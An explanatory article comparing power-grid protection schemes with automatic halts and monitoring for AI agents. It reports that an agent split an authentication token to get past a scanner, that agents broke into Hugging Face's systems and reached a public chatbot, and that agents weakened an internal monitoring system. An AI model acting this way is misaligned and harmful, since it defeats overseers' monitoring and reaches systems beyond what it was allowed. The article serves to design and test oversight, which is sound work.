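# Automatic halts for AI systems that depend on monitoring signals

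## What an automatic halt consists of

An automatic halt stops a system, or puts it into a harmless state, when a monitor signals danger. Electric grids, railways and chemical plants have long depended on such halts, and in 2026 developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began to build them for their own models. The monitor is often in a different place from the equipment that stops the system, so its signal has to travel over a wire, radio link or computer network. If the signal never arrives, the system keeps running despite the danger. Interference, a defect or a monitoring error can also produce a signal when nothing is wrong, causing an unnecessary halt.

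### The chain of parts

An automatic halt has five parts, and all of them have to work. A sensor records what the system is doing, and a monitor examines the record for signs of danger. A link carries the monitor's result to where the halt happens. A decision rule there determines whether the result is enough to trigger a halt, and an actuator stops the system. The sensor, monitor and link make up the monitoring channel. Protection engineers, who design these schemes for the power grid, call the halt a trip.

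Suppose a high-voltage line runs between two substations, with a circuit breaker at each end. A transformer at the near end develops a fault, and the breaker that should separate it from the line jams, so current keeps arriving from the far end. The relay at the near end, a small computer that measures current and voltage, sends a command to the far substation, and the breaker there opens. Engineers call this a direct transfer trip. ABB (2013), which makes such equipment, lists breaker back-up and transformer protection as typical uses and says the method is rarely used to protect lines. According to a relay manual from GE, another manufacturer, the breaker opens when a command arrives, without any further condition, so the designers of the link have to prevent interference from being mistaken for a command.

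OpenAI built a chain with the same structure for its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole record of an agent's session as it grows, looking for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. If the monitor finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

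An earlier case gave OpenAI a reason to monitor whole sessions instead of single actions. A scanner had blocked an agent's attempt to use an authentication token, a kind of password. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the command ran, so the complete token never appeared where the scanner could detect it.

### Missed and needless halts

A demand is an occasion on which the system ought to stop. A missed halt is a failure to stop when there is a demand, and a needless halt is a stop without one. Grid engineers have a term for avoiding each error. *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity* (Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras, 2016) defines dependability as the certainty that protection will trip when it should, and security, which here has nothing to do with intruders, as the certainty that it will not trip when it should not.

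Tripping when needed and avoiding needless trips conflict even when just two relays guard one breaker. Engineers can wire the relay contacts in parallel, so that either relay alone opens the breaker, or in series, so that both must operate to open it. Parallel wiring protects against a dead relay but lets one faulty relay cause a needless trip. Series wiring protects against that needless trip but lets one dead relay block a needed one. Suppose, for illustration, that each relay misses one demand in a hundred, gives a false alarm in one quiet period in a hundred, and errs independently of the others. If *p* is the chance that one relay errs, parallel wiring misses a demand with probability *p*² and trips needlessly with probability 2*p* − *p*². Series wiring swaps these probabilities. When two relays out of three must operate to open the breaker, both errors have probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

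| Arrangement | Missed halts (share of demands) | Needless halts (share of quiet periods) |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Voting among three relays does better than a single relay in both columns, and Altuve and colleagues report its use in some wide-area schemes where security is especially important. The improvement comes from buying more equipment, and it is smaller if one cause can disable several relays at once.

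Permissive tripping, which GE contrasts with direct tripping, applies the "both must agree" logic to the link, so the far breaker opens only if a command arrives while the relay at that end has itself detected the start of a fault. A burst of noise on the link therefore cannot open the breaker alone, and GE notes that the link has to meet less severe requirements. However, a genuine command has no effect if the receiving relay fails to detect the fault. Noise on a link can both block genuine commands and create unwanted ones, and an ABB manual for one of its transmission devices gives separate figures for each.

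With a single monitor, the same choice is made by setting a threshold. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, a short guide to halting AI systems in operation, gives the example of a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses when its confidence drops below 85% or its error rate exceeds 2%. Stricter limits catch more failures but also interrupt the system more often when it is working properly.

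Choosing a threshold is harder when few sessions call for a halt, because even a low false-alarm rate can then cause more needless halts than necessary ones. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 sessions, ten of which call for a halt. If it flags 90% of the dangerous sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, it misses one necessary halt and causes about 100 needless ones. If a higher threshold reduces those rates to 70% and 0.1%, the needless halts fall to about ten, but the missed halts rise to three.

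OpenAI made the first version of its session safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. It says this has not weakened them. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had earlier misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. This is weak evidence that missed halts are rare, because OpenAI gave no counts, graded the misses itself, and acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

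The balance between needless halts and missed ones depends on how much harm each does. Altuve and colleagues observe that protection engineers traditionally favour dependability, because a grid has spare paths and can usually bear the loss of a healthy line. They add that this is changing because modern grids have less redundancy. By contrast, the Alan Turing Institute says that in some AI services where time is short, a false alarm may do more harm than the failure it was meant to prevent.

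### The safe state and where fail-safe design came from

A halt is supposed to bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can do no further harm. A train is in a safe state when it is standing still, and a faulty transformer is in one when it is cut off from every source of current. A fail-safe design also reaches the safe state when the protective equipment itself breaks.

IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces fail-safe design to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, where a broken wire or a failed relay made a signal show "stop" instead of a false "proceed". With a mechanical semaphore, a signaller pulls a cable to move the arm to "proceed", and if the cable snaps, gravity returns the arm to "stop". The electrical counterpart is the de-energise-to-safe principle, which makes the unpowered state the safe one, so a power cut has the same effect as an order to stop.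 IEEE distinguishes fail-safe design from redundancy, because a spare component makes a failure less likely but does not guarantee that a failure will be harmless.

In a direct transfer trip, by contrast, the far breaker opens only if it receives a command. On a simple link that carries no signal until then, a cut cable looks the same as normal operation. Engineers could make the breaker open whenever the link failed, but then every cut cable would take a working power line out of service.

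The safe state is harder to define for AI systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the software that runs a model checks with this service before fulfilling a job's request. Once someone has stopped the job, the service rejects its requests and the model produces no more output for it. The job's own code keeps running, but the model cannot give it new instructions. A program that an agent started earlier may also keep running after the halt, and a password it has already passed on may still work.

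### The signals an AI monitor can use

A relay measures current and voltage, and engineers can calculate how a short circuit disturbs both. There is no single comparable measurement for an AI agent, so developers combine several kinds of evidence.

One signal is the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's monitors search this text, along with the agent's actions, for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. The text can be surprisingly explicit about the model's intentions. For example, the agent that split up the authentication token wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. A monitor that relies on this text depends on the model continuing to write its intentions down.

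Detectors on internal activity examine the numbers a model computes while it produces text, looking for patterns that accompany harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, a paper by Andy Zou listed in the Alan Turing Institute's guide, describes a related technique that interrupts harmful patterns inside the model during generation. Because this protection is inside the model, it does not need a separate link to carry a warning.

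Tool and network logs record what an agent did, regardless of what the agent wrote about its actions. They became a priority for OpenAI after July 2026, when its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI sets out a common baseline of records covering network traffic and the use of accounts and permissions. OpenAI also adds sensors on host machines that look for programs gaining privileges, and decoys that serve as tripwires.

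Logs still have to be read correctly. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found an error in September 2026. In some alerts, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had been taken as a sign that it had failed to reach an outside service, although its requests had gone out.

A heartbeat is a message that one component sends at fixed intervals. A missing heartbeat shows that the sender or the link has failed, so the message does not need to carry any information about the agent's behaviour. The watchdog timer is an old, similar hardware mechanism that restarts a processor if the software does not respond within a set time.

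These signals help only where someone collects them. OpenAI had monitors for written reasoning before July, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that they did not run on the evaluations from which the attack came. OpenAI now requires them wherever models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

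### What a halt can stop

Grid engineers try to clear a fault while disconnecting as little as possible, which they call selectivity. AI developers must also choose how much to halt. The smallest unit is a session, which the user can restart after a false alarm. A Control Room job can be larger, such as an entire evaluation, and may use more than one model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. OpenAI has also halted a training run, the long computation in which a model learns, after an agent inside it reached a public chatbot on 20 September 2026.

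A wider halt covers a whole class of workloads. OpenAI is developing tools that find and stop evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task, so responders don't have to find each run separately. The widest halt covers every copy of a model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the research model chiefly responsible. Nobody can start a new copy without access to the weights, but copies already running have to be stopped separately.

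How much evidence a halt should require depends on its scope. Wrongly pausing a session delays one user, while wrongly stopping a training run idles expensive machines and holds up a whole research team. But a narrow halt can miss the danger. In July, many agents shared their discoveries, so stopping any one session would have left the others running. People currently make some of these decisions, although OpenAI's stated goal for severe cases is fully autonomous shutdown.

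An automatic halt of any scope raises two questions about its monitoring channel. The first is how the receiver can tell that the channel works, since silence may mean either that all is well or that the link is dead. Grid engineers address this with a guard signal, which the sender transmits continuously in normal operation. The second is whether the monitored system can influence the channel. This matters more for AI agents, which routinely edit software, than for a power grid, where a short circuit cannot change a relay's settings. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). An OpenAI researcher cited in Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026) said the agents had altered monitoring in the code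 they were working on and had not disabled the monitoring of themselves.

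## Checking that the link works before a halt signal is accepted

The guard signal shows that the link works and also lets grid engineers screen trip commands. The receiver acts on a command only if a healthy guard signal came just before it. This rule, called guard-before-trip logic, is meant to prevent needless halts, which far outnumber missed ones on power grids. *Design and Application Considerations for User-Programmable Bits Over Protection Channels* (Eyasu, Le and colleagues, 2013) cites a North American study from 2011 and 2012 in which 94% of the wrong operations by protection equipment were false trips. About a quarter of the false trips caused by communication problems occurred when the grid had no fault.

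### Guard before trip

One common link is power-line carrier, which sends a radio-frequency signal along the power line. In the example exchange below, the equipment is centred on 200 kHz and can shift 250 Hz up or down.

1. In normal operation the sender transmits at 200.25 kHz, the guard frequency, with a power of 1 watt. The receiver registers that the guard is present.
2. When the relay at the sending end detects a fault, the sender shifts to 199.75 kHz, the trip frequency, and raises its power to 10 watts to get through the electrical disturbance.
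3. The receiver loses the guard and starts a short timer.
4. If the trip frequency arrives before the timer runs out, the receiver passes the command on. If the guard was already missing beforehand, the receiver ignores the command.

The receiver needs the timer because a short gap separates the two signals. GE's manual for one of its line relays, *D90Plus Line Distance Protection System*, describes a momentary loss of guard on every normal trip, while the channel switches frequencies. Typical settings allow 4 to 32 milliseconds for the gap, and 8 is usually enough.

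Another GE relay, which compares the timing of the current at the two ends of a line, checks the guard at the instant a fault begins. According to *L60 Line Phase Comparison System*, if the guard is absent, the relay blocks this form of tripping until the fault detector resets. If the guard is present, the signal should switch to the trip frequency within 15 milliseconds, after which the relay continues to compare the currents. If both frequencies vanish during the fault, the relay may still trip within a limited time.

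Without the guard rule, the receiver would act on anything that resembled the trip frequency. Nearby lightning or switching produces noise over a wide range of frequencies, including 199.75 kHz, and a few milliseconds of it could open the breaker. Noise rarely reproduces the whole sequence, in which a steady guard disappears and the trip frequency then appears alone. More often it adds energy at both frequencies at once or drowns out both. An ABB instruction leaflet, *I.L. 40-386.3*, also calls for the receiver to lock out tripping after a short delay if the signal becomes too weak relative to the noise. Engineers can narrow the band of frequencies that the receiver admits, which keeps out noise but slows the response.

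A link that has just been restored can also cause a needless halt. While a technician reconnects a cable, the signal may come and go several times within a second, and the receiver could mistake one of these transients for a command. The sender may also be stuck on the trip frequency, perhaps because someone left it in test mode, in which case the repaired link immediately delivers a trip command even though there is no fault.

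GE's relay therefore has a restoration timer, which requires the guard to be present for a set time before the scheme goes back into service. The setting is typically 100 to 500 milliseconds, and often 150. Suppose it is 150, and the guard returns for 60 milliseconds, drops out for 10 and then stays. The count restarts at the second return, so the receiver accepts commands 220 milliseconds after the guard first returned. A sender stuck on the trip frequency never produces a guard, so its command never takes effect. The default setting is only 15 milliseconds, so engineers have to remember to change it.

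The timer makes the receiver ignore genuine commands for a short period. If a link drops out ten times a day and the timer adds 150 milliseconds each time, the extra delay is 1.5 seconds, or about 0.002% of the day. That is negligible if faults and dropouts are unrelated, but on power-line carrier they can coincide, because the short circuit that makes a command necessary can also block a signal travelling along the same wires.

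### Errors in digital messages

Relays on a digital link constantly exchange short messages, nearly all of which carry the value "do not trip". These messages serve the same purpose as the guard signal. In one protocol that Eyasu and colleagues describe, a relay sends a message about every 4 milliseconds. The receiver can check each message separately, but messages can go wrong in ways that a tone cannot.

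Railway engineers have a standard list of these errors in EN 50159 (NEN, 2010), which covers safety messages between pieces of railway equipment. The causes it describes range from broken wires and misaligned antennas to lightning and unauthorised software changes, but each reaches the receiver as one or more of seven basic message errors. The industrial standard IEC 61784-3 covers the same kinds of error on factory networks. The definitions in the table follow the draft of a new edition of the railway standard, *prEN 50159:2025* (2025), and the effects listed are how each error could affect an automatic halt if unchecked.

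| Error | What happens | Possible effect on a halt | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The data in a message change | Needless or missed halt | Checksum |
| Loss (deletion) | A message disappears from the stream | Missed halt | Sequence number, which shows a gap; time-out if nothing follows |
| Repetition | A message arrives more than once | An old alarm causes a needless halt | Sequence number or timestamp |
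| Wrong order | Messages arrive in a different order | An old "all clear" replaces a new alarm | Sequence number or timestamp |
| Delay | A message arrives later than intended | Late halt | Timestamp or time-out |
| Insertion | An extra message enters the stream | Needless halt | Sender and receiver addresses; sequence number |
| Masquerade | Someone makes a false message look authentic | Needless or missed halt | Cryptographic authentication |

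A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. Eyasu and colleagues estimated how often a corrupted message would pass this check on a poor link, where about one packet in ten has a flipped bit. They considered packets of 255 bits with a 16-bit checksum, which always detects up to four flipped bits, and pessimistically assumed that it misses all errors of more than four. Under that assumption, about eight packets in 100 million would be corrupted and still pass.

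However, the relay in their example sends 250 packets a second, or nearly 8 billion a year, so about 650 bad packets would get through every year if the link stayed that poor. With a 32-bit checksum, the same calculation gives one bad packet in almost 48,000 years. They also tested the longer checksum in the laboratory, on relays set to trip if any of four test bits arrived wrong. No relay tripped during two months of testing with 1.3 billion bursts of noise.

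Waiting for a second message improves security with an even smaller downside. One widely used protocol has 24 check bits and lets through fewer than one undetected error per 10 million noise bursts. Requiring the trip command in two successive messages reduces that rate by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 16.7 million, and delays the trip by only 4 milliseconds. Requiring two trip bits within the same message only halves the rate, because the bits in a corrupted message that passes the checksum are more or less random. Both trip bits are therefore set a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for one bit.

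The factor of 16.7 million holds only if the noise scrambles each message independently. Real noise often comes in bursts, and Michel, Pleinka and colleagues, in *Digital Communications for Relay Protection*, consider a burst more likely to mislead an error check than a low, steady rate of errors. Eyasu and colleagues are less worried about short bursts, because a 16-bit checksum detects every burst that spans fewer than 16 bits. A longer burst can get through, with a probability of roughly one in 65,000 if it thoroughly scrambles the packet.

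Relays can also make the check stricter or looser depending on conditions. In one arrangement, the receiver acts on a trip command at once if it has also detected a disturbance on the grid, and otherwise waits until the command appears in three messages in a row. Unlike permissive tripping, this lets a repeated command through even when the local relay has detected nothing. Another arrangement switches to a slower, more cautious count when the link deteriorates, for example when more than 20 of the last 10,000 packets are missing.

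Checksums do not catch an intact message that goes to the wrong place. Eyasu and colleagues report a case in which two pairs of relays shared a multiplexer, a device that carries several data streams over one line by giving each its own time slot. The multiplexer malfunctioned and swapped two slots, so relays in one pair received messages meant for the other. All four relays used the same address, so they accepted the messages, and a breaker tripped needlessly.

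In another case, a technician replaced a card in a running multiplexer, and a relay began to receive its own data. The relay compares the currents at the ends of a line, which should cancel out when the line is healthy. It treated its own measurement as coming from another end, so the currents did not cancel, and the relay tripped and sent trip commands to the other two relays on the line. The relays had gone into service with address checking switched off. Michel and colleagues think crossed and looped channels are likely enough that a dependable digital channel must have unique addresses.

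A receiver that relies on a time-out alone can also miss a delay, because a time-out measures the gap between messages. If a queue holds every message back by 20 minutes, the messages still arrive at regular intervals and the time-out never expires. A monitor that has fallen behind in reading an AI agent's logs could produce this pattern. A timestamp reveals the delay if the receiver can relate the sender's clock to its own. The railway draft allows for a clock that all participants share, or for two devices that exchange timestamps and compare them.

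Sequence numbers, addresses and ordinary checksums offer little protection against masquerade, because anyone who knows the format can produce correct ones. Authentication adds a code that a forger can't produce without a secret key. The railway standard requires the full set of defences only on networks where unauthorised access is a real risk. On a closed network with a fixed number of known devices, it accepts addresses, sequence numbers or timestamps, and a checksum. An AI developer's network would seldom qualify as closed, because new programs and agents constantly join it. The formal vote on the new edition, *EN 50159:2026* (2026), closed in May 2026. This edition refers designers to separate cybersecurity standards for networks open to intruders. Its draft text repeats a 2010 warning that the standard does not protect against misuse by authorised sources.

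### Heartbeats for AI agents

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for AI agents to report their condition to a central status server, and it includes most of these checks. No standards body has endorsed version 0.1, which was published for discussion in October 2026. Each message has a unique identifier, so the server can ignore duplicates, and a sequence number, so an old message that arrives late cannot replace newer information. Senders must also authenticate themselves.

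Under the protocol, an agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, at an interval of 1 to 300 seconds. The server marks the agent as unreachable if it receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, so the protocol tolerates one lost heartbeat but not two in a row. With an interval of 10 seconds, the limit is 25 seconds, which covers the heartbeats due at 10 and 20 seconds and allows 5 more seconds in case the second is late. With the longest interval, an agent could be out of contact for twelve and a half minutes before the server marked it as unreachable.

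ASP reports that an agent is unreachable and leaves it to the operator to decide whether to halt it. Suppose an operator attaches a halt to this report, and the network independently loses 1% of heartbeats. An agent that sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds sends 8,640 a day. If *k* consecutive losses trigger a halt, the expected number of false alarms is about 8,640 × 0.01^*k* a day. That is roughly six a week if two losses trigger a halt, and one every four months if three are required. Waiting for the third loss delays the halt by 10 seconds.

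Either rule might be acceptable for a single agent, but an operator with 1,000 agents would have about 860 needless halts a day under the two-loss rule and about nine under the three-loss rule.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that heartbeat losses are independent. They change greatly if the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall but each loss has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

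| Consecutive losses before a halt | Time since the last heartbeat | False alarms a day, independent losses | False alarms a day, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 86 | 43 |
| 2 | 25 seconds | 0.86 | 22 |
| 3 | 35 seconds | 0.009 | 11 |

Waiting for one more heartbeat cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 if losses are independent, but only by half if they come in bursts. In a burst, the cause of the first loss is often still present when the next heartbeat is due.

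Failures recorded on real links look much more like bursts. Eyasu and colleagues examined a fibre-optic link between two substations in Arizona that had 26 message failures in nearly three years. Nineteen occurred on one day and seven on another, probably during work on the fibre. A microwave link had 256 failures in seven months, also concentrated in short periods, most likely because of the weather. These are grid links from more than a decade ago, so an AI developer would need to measure its own network, but there is reason to expect bursts there too. ASP sends heartbeats over the web protocol HTTP, which normally runs on software that resends lost packets, so a single error should seldom stop a heartbeat from arriving. Missing heartbeats are more likely to come from an outage or an overloaded machine, and both tend to last.

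An operator can deal with bursts by setting the time-out longer than a typical outage, or by sending heartbeats over a second route that uses separate equipment. Adding one more heartbeat to the count helps only if it extends the wait beyond a typical outage.

Substation relays shorten the wait by sending heartbeats more often after a signal changes. Franco, Rocha and Dolezilek (2016), in *Improving Reliability and Security of Protection Algorithms Via Signal Message Supervision*, describe relays that typically send a message once a second in quiet periods. When a signal changes, the relay sends a new message immediately and repeats it after about 4 milliseconds, then at growing intervals until it returns to the quiet rate. Each message also includes the length of time it remains valid, which the sender sets at two or three times the current interval.

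How fast the receiver detects a failure depends heavily on the stated validity. Franco and colleagues work through a case in which the link fails just after the first message of a new event. If the validity times follow the actual intervals, the receiver detects the failure after 12 milliseconds. If the sender always states 500 milliseconds, detection takes 1.5 seconds, and if it always states 2 seconds, detection takes 6 seconds. Until then, the receiving relay keeps using old information during the event it is supposed to respond to.

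ASP has no counterpart to GE's restoration timer. The server must restore an unreachable agent's status as soon as the agent sends any message. On an unstable connection, the status could therefore switch back and forth repeatedly, and a halt attached to it would switch too unless the operator added a waiting period. Requiring several good heartbeats before restoring the status would serve the same purpose as the 150 milliseconds of steady guard on the grid.

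### Checking that the monitor still detects danger

A heartbeat proves that something is sending, but not that the agent is doing its job. Gosmar and colleagues note that an agent's program may run several threads in parallel, so one thread can keep sending heartbeats while the thread that does the work is stuck. They recommend sending heartbeats from the main work loop and including a counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step. If the counter doesn't change for too long during a task, the server marks the agent as stalled. The server may also contact an agent that has gone silent. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in the path that carries its reports.

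Monitors need to be checked too, because an agent's heartbeat does not show whether anything is watching it. In ASP, the programs that monitor other agents send their own heartbeats. If a monitor stops running, its heartbeats stop, and the coordinating system can restrict the agents it was watching. A progress counter would also show whether a monitor is still working through records.

A monitor can keep sending a regular heartbeat and a rising counter after it has stopped detecting anything. Suppose a software update renames the field in which the agents' logs store their commands. The monitor still reads the old field, which is now empty, and classifies every session as harmless. Its messages are authentic and arrive intact, in order and on time, but their contents are wrong. Power engineers face a similar limit. Franco and colleagues note that message supervision cannot verify the inputs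 that measure voltage and current, although a relay can include separate diagnostics for those inputs in its messages.

An end-to-end check covers this gap by passing a known test case through the monitor. For an AI monitor, the operator would write a session record of behaviour that should raise an alarm, such as an agent splitting up a password to get it past a scanner, place it where real records enter the channel, and wait for the alarm. If the alarm arrives in time, the logs, the monitor and the link all worked on that case. Otherwise, one of them has failed, and heartbeats can help narrow down which. To include the actuator, the operator can attach the record to a dummy session and check that the session stops.

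Test records have to look like any other record to the monitor, because a monitor that recognises tests may handle them differently. The operator should therefore keep the list of test records only at the receiving end, where it also prevents a test alarm from halting real work. The test should also include harmless records, because otherwise a monitor that raises an alarm on everything would pass.

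Such tests are harder to interpret for an AI monitor than for a relay, because even a healthy monitor misses some cases. A monitor that normally detects 90% of a certain kind of misbehaviour fails one test in ten on average, even when nothing is wrong. If the test cases are independent, three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand, so they are good evidence of a breakdown. A gradual decline takes many more tests to detect. If the detection rate falls to 70%, the monitor will still pass most individual tests, but its expected detections in 100 cases will drop from 90 to 70, which is well outside the usual chance variation of three to five cases.

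A successful test is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch kinds of misbehaviour that the test did not include, and operators have to repeat it whenever someone changes the monitor or the logs. The test also covers only the place where the operator inserts the record. OpenAI's monitors for written reasoning did not cover the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, yet they could have sent regular heartbeats throughout. A test record placed among the evaluations' own logs would have raised no alarm, which would have shown that the monitors did not cover them.

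## What the system does when the link cannot be verified

A receiver that follows guard-before-trip logic cannot halt anything while the link is down, because it ignores genuine commands along with false ones. Designers therefore need another rule for outages.

Four rules are common when a system loses the link. The system can halt immediately, or it can keep running. It can halt on a local alarm unless a remote message blocks the halt. It can also halt on a local alarm alone, but only for a fraction of a second after the loss.

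### Halting or continuing on loss

Under a halt-on-loss policy, the system needs a live signal to keep running. Software engineers call this failing closed. It applies the de-energise-to-safe principle to the link. In a chemical plant, for example, an electromagnet can hold a fuel valve open against a spring, and the spring closes the valve whenever the current stops.

On the power grid, people usually carry out the shutdown when a link fails, and they may take hours to do it. In *Performance Issues With Directional Comparison Blocking Schemes*, Stevens, Fischer and Kasztenny propose a design for Australian power lines with several communication routes. They cite a contingency rule that gives the utility 16 hours to repair a failure before it has to disconnect the line. If every route fails, the control centre disconnects the line until one works again.

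Ontario has a similar practice for lines whose failure could affect the wider grid of north-eastern North America. Hodder, Kasztenny and Fischer (2012), in *Backup Considerations for Line Current Differential Protection*, explain that each of these lines has two separate protection systems. If both lose the ability to trip instantly, operators must disconnect the line, even if slower protection still works.

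Permissive and direct transfer trips follow the rule of continuing on loss, or failing open, because neither can happen without a message. Losing the link has milder consequences in a permissive scheme, because the relay at the far end can measure the fault itself. Without permission to trip at once, it waits, typically about 400 milliseconds, and then trips if the fault is still there. A direct transfer trip is often used where the local relay cannot detect the fault, so losing the link may leave that end unprotected.

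### Halting unless a remote message blocks it

In a blocking scheme, the message prevents a trip instead of permitting one. Suppose a relay protects a line 100 kilometres long and is set to detect faults up to 120 kilometres away, so that it does not miss a fault near the far end because of measurement error. The relay then cannot reliably distinguish a fault at 98 kilometres, on its own line, from one at 103 kilometres, on the next line. The relay at the far end can, because the fault on the next line is behind it. Whenever it detects a fault behind it, it sends a "block" message. The near relay waits briefly after detecting a fault and trips if no block message arrives.

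If the link is down, a blocking scheme still trips for a fault on its own line. But because the blocking signal never arrives, it also trips for a fault on the next line and disconnects its own healthy line. *Permissive or Blocking Pilot Protection Schemes?* (Kasztenny, Mynam and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the main difference from permissive schemes. When equipment fails, a blocking scheme loses security, while a permissive one loses dependability.

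Blocking suited power-line carrier because the message only has to cross a healthy line. A short circuit on the protected line could drown out the signal, but in that case the scheme needs no message.

Waiting for a block slows every trip. Stevens and colleagues give a time budget for a grid running at 50 cycles a second, where the far end has to clear a fault within 120 milliseconds. A fast relay takes 20 milliseconds to detect the fault, and the breaker and its auxiliary relay take another 45. That leaves at most 55 milliseconds for the block to arrive.

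Stevens and colleagues describe five field cases in which blocking schemes tripped wrongly. In one, bird droppings caused a fault on one of two parallel lines. The protection correctly disconnected the faulty line but also tripped the healthy one. The relay that should have sent the blocking signal was only about a third as sensitive as the relay meant to receive it, so it sent nothing.

In three other cases the block came, but too late to be of use:

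- A utility replaced an old relay with a faster one, which detected the fault 13 milliseconds before the relay at the other end. The block arrived 2 milliseconds before the deadline, and the relay tripped before it had finished processing it.
- A block arrived 10 milliseconds before the deadline, but custom logic in the relay took an extra 12 milliseconds to process it.
- Communications staff had deliberately delayed the blocking signal to meet a specification of 15 to 20 milliseconds, which was meant for direct transfer trips.

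In the remaining case the line did have a fault, but the scheme opened all three phases when it should have opened only one. None of these cases involved a broken link. A blocking scheme treats a late message like a lost one, so it can disconnect healthy lines even when its link works.

Utilities can send the block over two independent routes and let either message prevent the trip. They can also require a healthy guard signal before the scheme may trip. Requiring the guard signal prevents needless trips during an outage, but it removes the blocking scheme's main advantage, the ability to trip for a real fault when the link is dead.

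Kasztenny and colleagues propose sending both permission and block messages over a digital link. If permission arrives, the relay trips at once. If neither message arrives, it trips after the usual wait. This makes normal trips faster and lets engineers allow more time for a late block. When the link is down, however, the combined scheme behaves like a blocking scheme and can still disconnect a healthy line.

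### A short window after the loss

An unblocking scheme is a permissive scheme with an exception for links that fail at the same moment as the line. It is based on the assumption that, when the signal travels along the protected line, a sudden loss of signal is much more likely to come from a fault on that line than from one elsewhere. For a short time after the loss, the relay therefore acts on its own alarm alone.

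The default settings in GE's *D90 Plus Line Distance Protection System* let a relay trip without a trip command if the guard signal disappears and the relay detects a fault ahead of it but none behind it. The relay first waits 8 milliseconds in case a command is on its way. Its permission to trip this way ends 150 milliseconds after the signal is lost, which leaves a window of 142 milliseconds. After that the scheme locks out, and a local alarm no longer produces a fast trip.

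The short window greatly reduces the risk of tripping for an unrelated fault. Suppose a relay detects 20 faults a year on neighbouring lines, and its link fails for an hour for some other reason. A blocking scheme could trip wrongly at any time during that hour, and the chance of a neighbouring fault in that time is about 1 in 440. An unblocking scheme with a window of 142 milliseconds could trip wrongly only during that window, and the chance of a neighbouring fault then is about 1 in 11 million. However, the unblocking scheme cannot make a fast trip for a fault on its own line during the rest of the hour.

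If there are two links, Kasztenny and colleagues suggest opening the window only once both are down. The failure of one link then has no effect, because the other can still carry a command.

The table compares the four rules, assuming that everything except the link works. A missed halt here means the scheme itself does not act, although slower backup protection still may.

| Rule | Link up, demand | Link up, no demand | Link down, demand | Link down, no demand |
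|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on loss | Halts | Keeps running | Halts | Needless halt |
| Continue on loss | Halts | Keeps running | Missed halt | Keeps running |
| Halt on a local alarm unless blocked | Halts after a short wait | Keeps running, because a block overrides any local alarm | Halts if there is a local alarm | Needless halt if there is a local alarm |
| Short window, then lock-out | Halts | Keeps running | Halts on a local alarm within the window; missed halt afterwards | Keeps running unless there is a local alarm within the window |

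### Falling back on local protection

Some relays switch to another way of detecting faults when they lose their link. A differential relay, for example, needs current measurements from the other end of the line. Hodder and colleagues describe how such a relay can fall back on distance protection, which uses the local voltage and current to estimate how far away a fault is.

Distance protection can trip at once for faults on the nearest 70 to 80% of the line. It must delay its trip for faults on the rest, because the fault might be just past the far end. The delay is typically 333 to 500 milliseconds, and engineers can shorten it to 200 to 250 milliseconds when the differential relay is unavailable. They can also extend the instant trip to cover the whole line. The relay will then sometimes disconnect a healthy line for a fault just beyond it, but automatic reclosing can restore the line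 soon after.

Engineers also have to decide when the fallback should start. A fallback that runs all the time adds its own needless trips to those of the differential relay. But if it starts only after the relay has marked the link as failed, an intermittent link may severely delay or prevent a trip. Hodder and colleagues therefore suggest that keeping the instant trip for the nearest part of the line on at all times may help.

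### When halting on loss is worth its cost

The choice between halting and continuing on loss depends on two expected costs. Let *P* be the chance that a demand occurs during the outage, *N* the cost of a needless halt and *M* the cost of a missed one. Continuing costs *P* × *M* on average. Halting costs (1 − *P*) × *N*, because the halt is needless only if no demand occurs. When *P* is small, 1 − *P* is almost 1, so halting pays if

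*N* < *P* × *M*.

For a system with two demands a year and an outage of one hour, *P* is 2 ÷ 8,760, or 1 in 4,380. Halting is then worthwhile only if a missed halt costs more than 4,380 times as much as a needless one. If a needless halt costs $1,000, a missed one must cost more than about $4.4 million.

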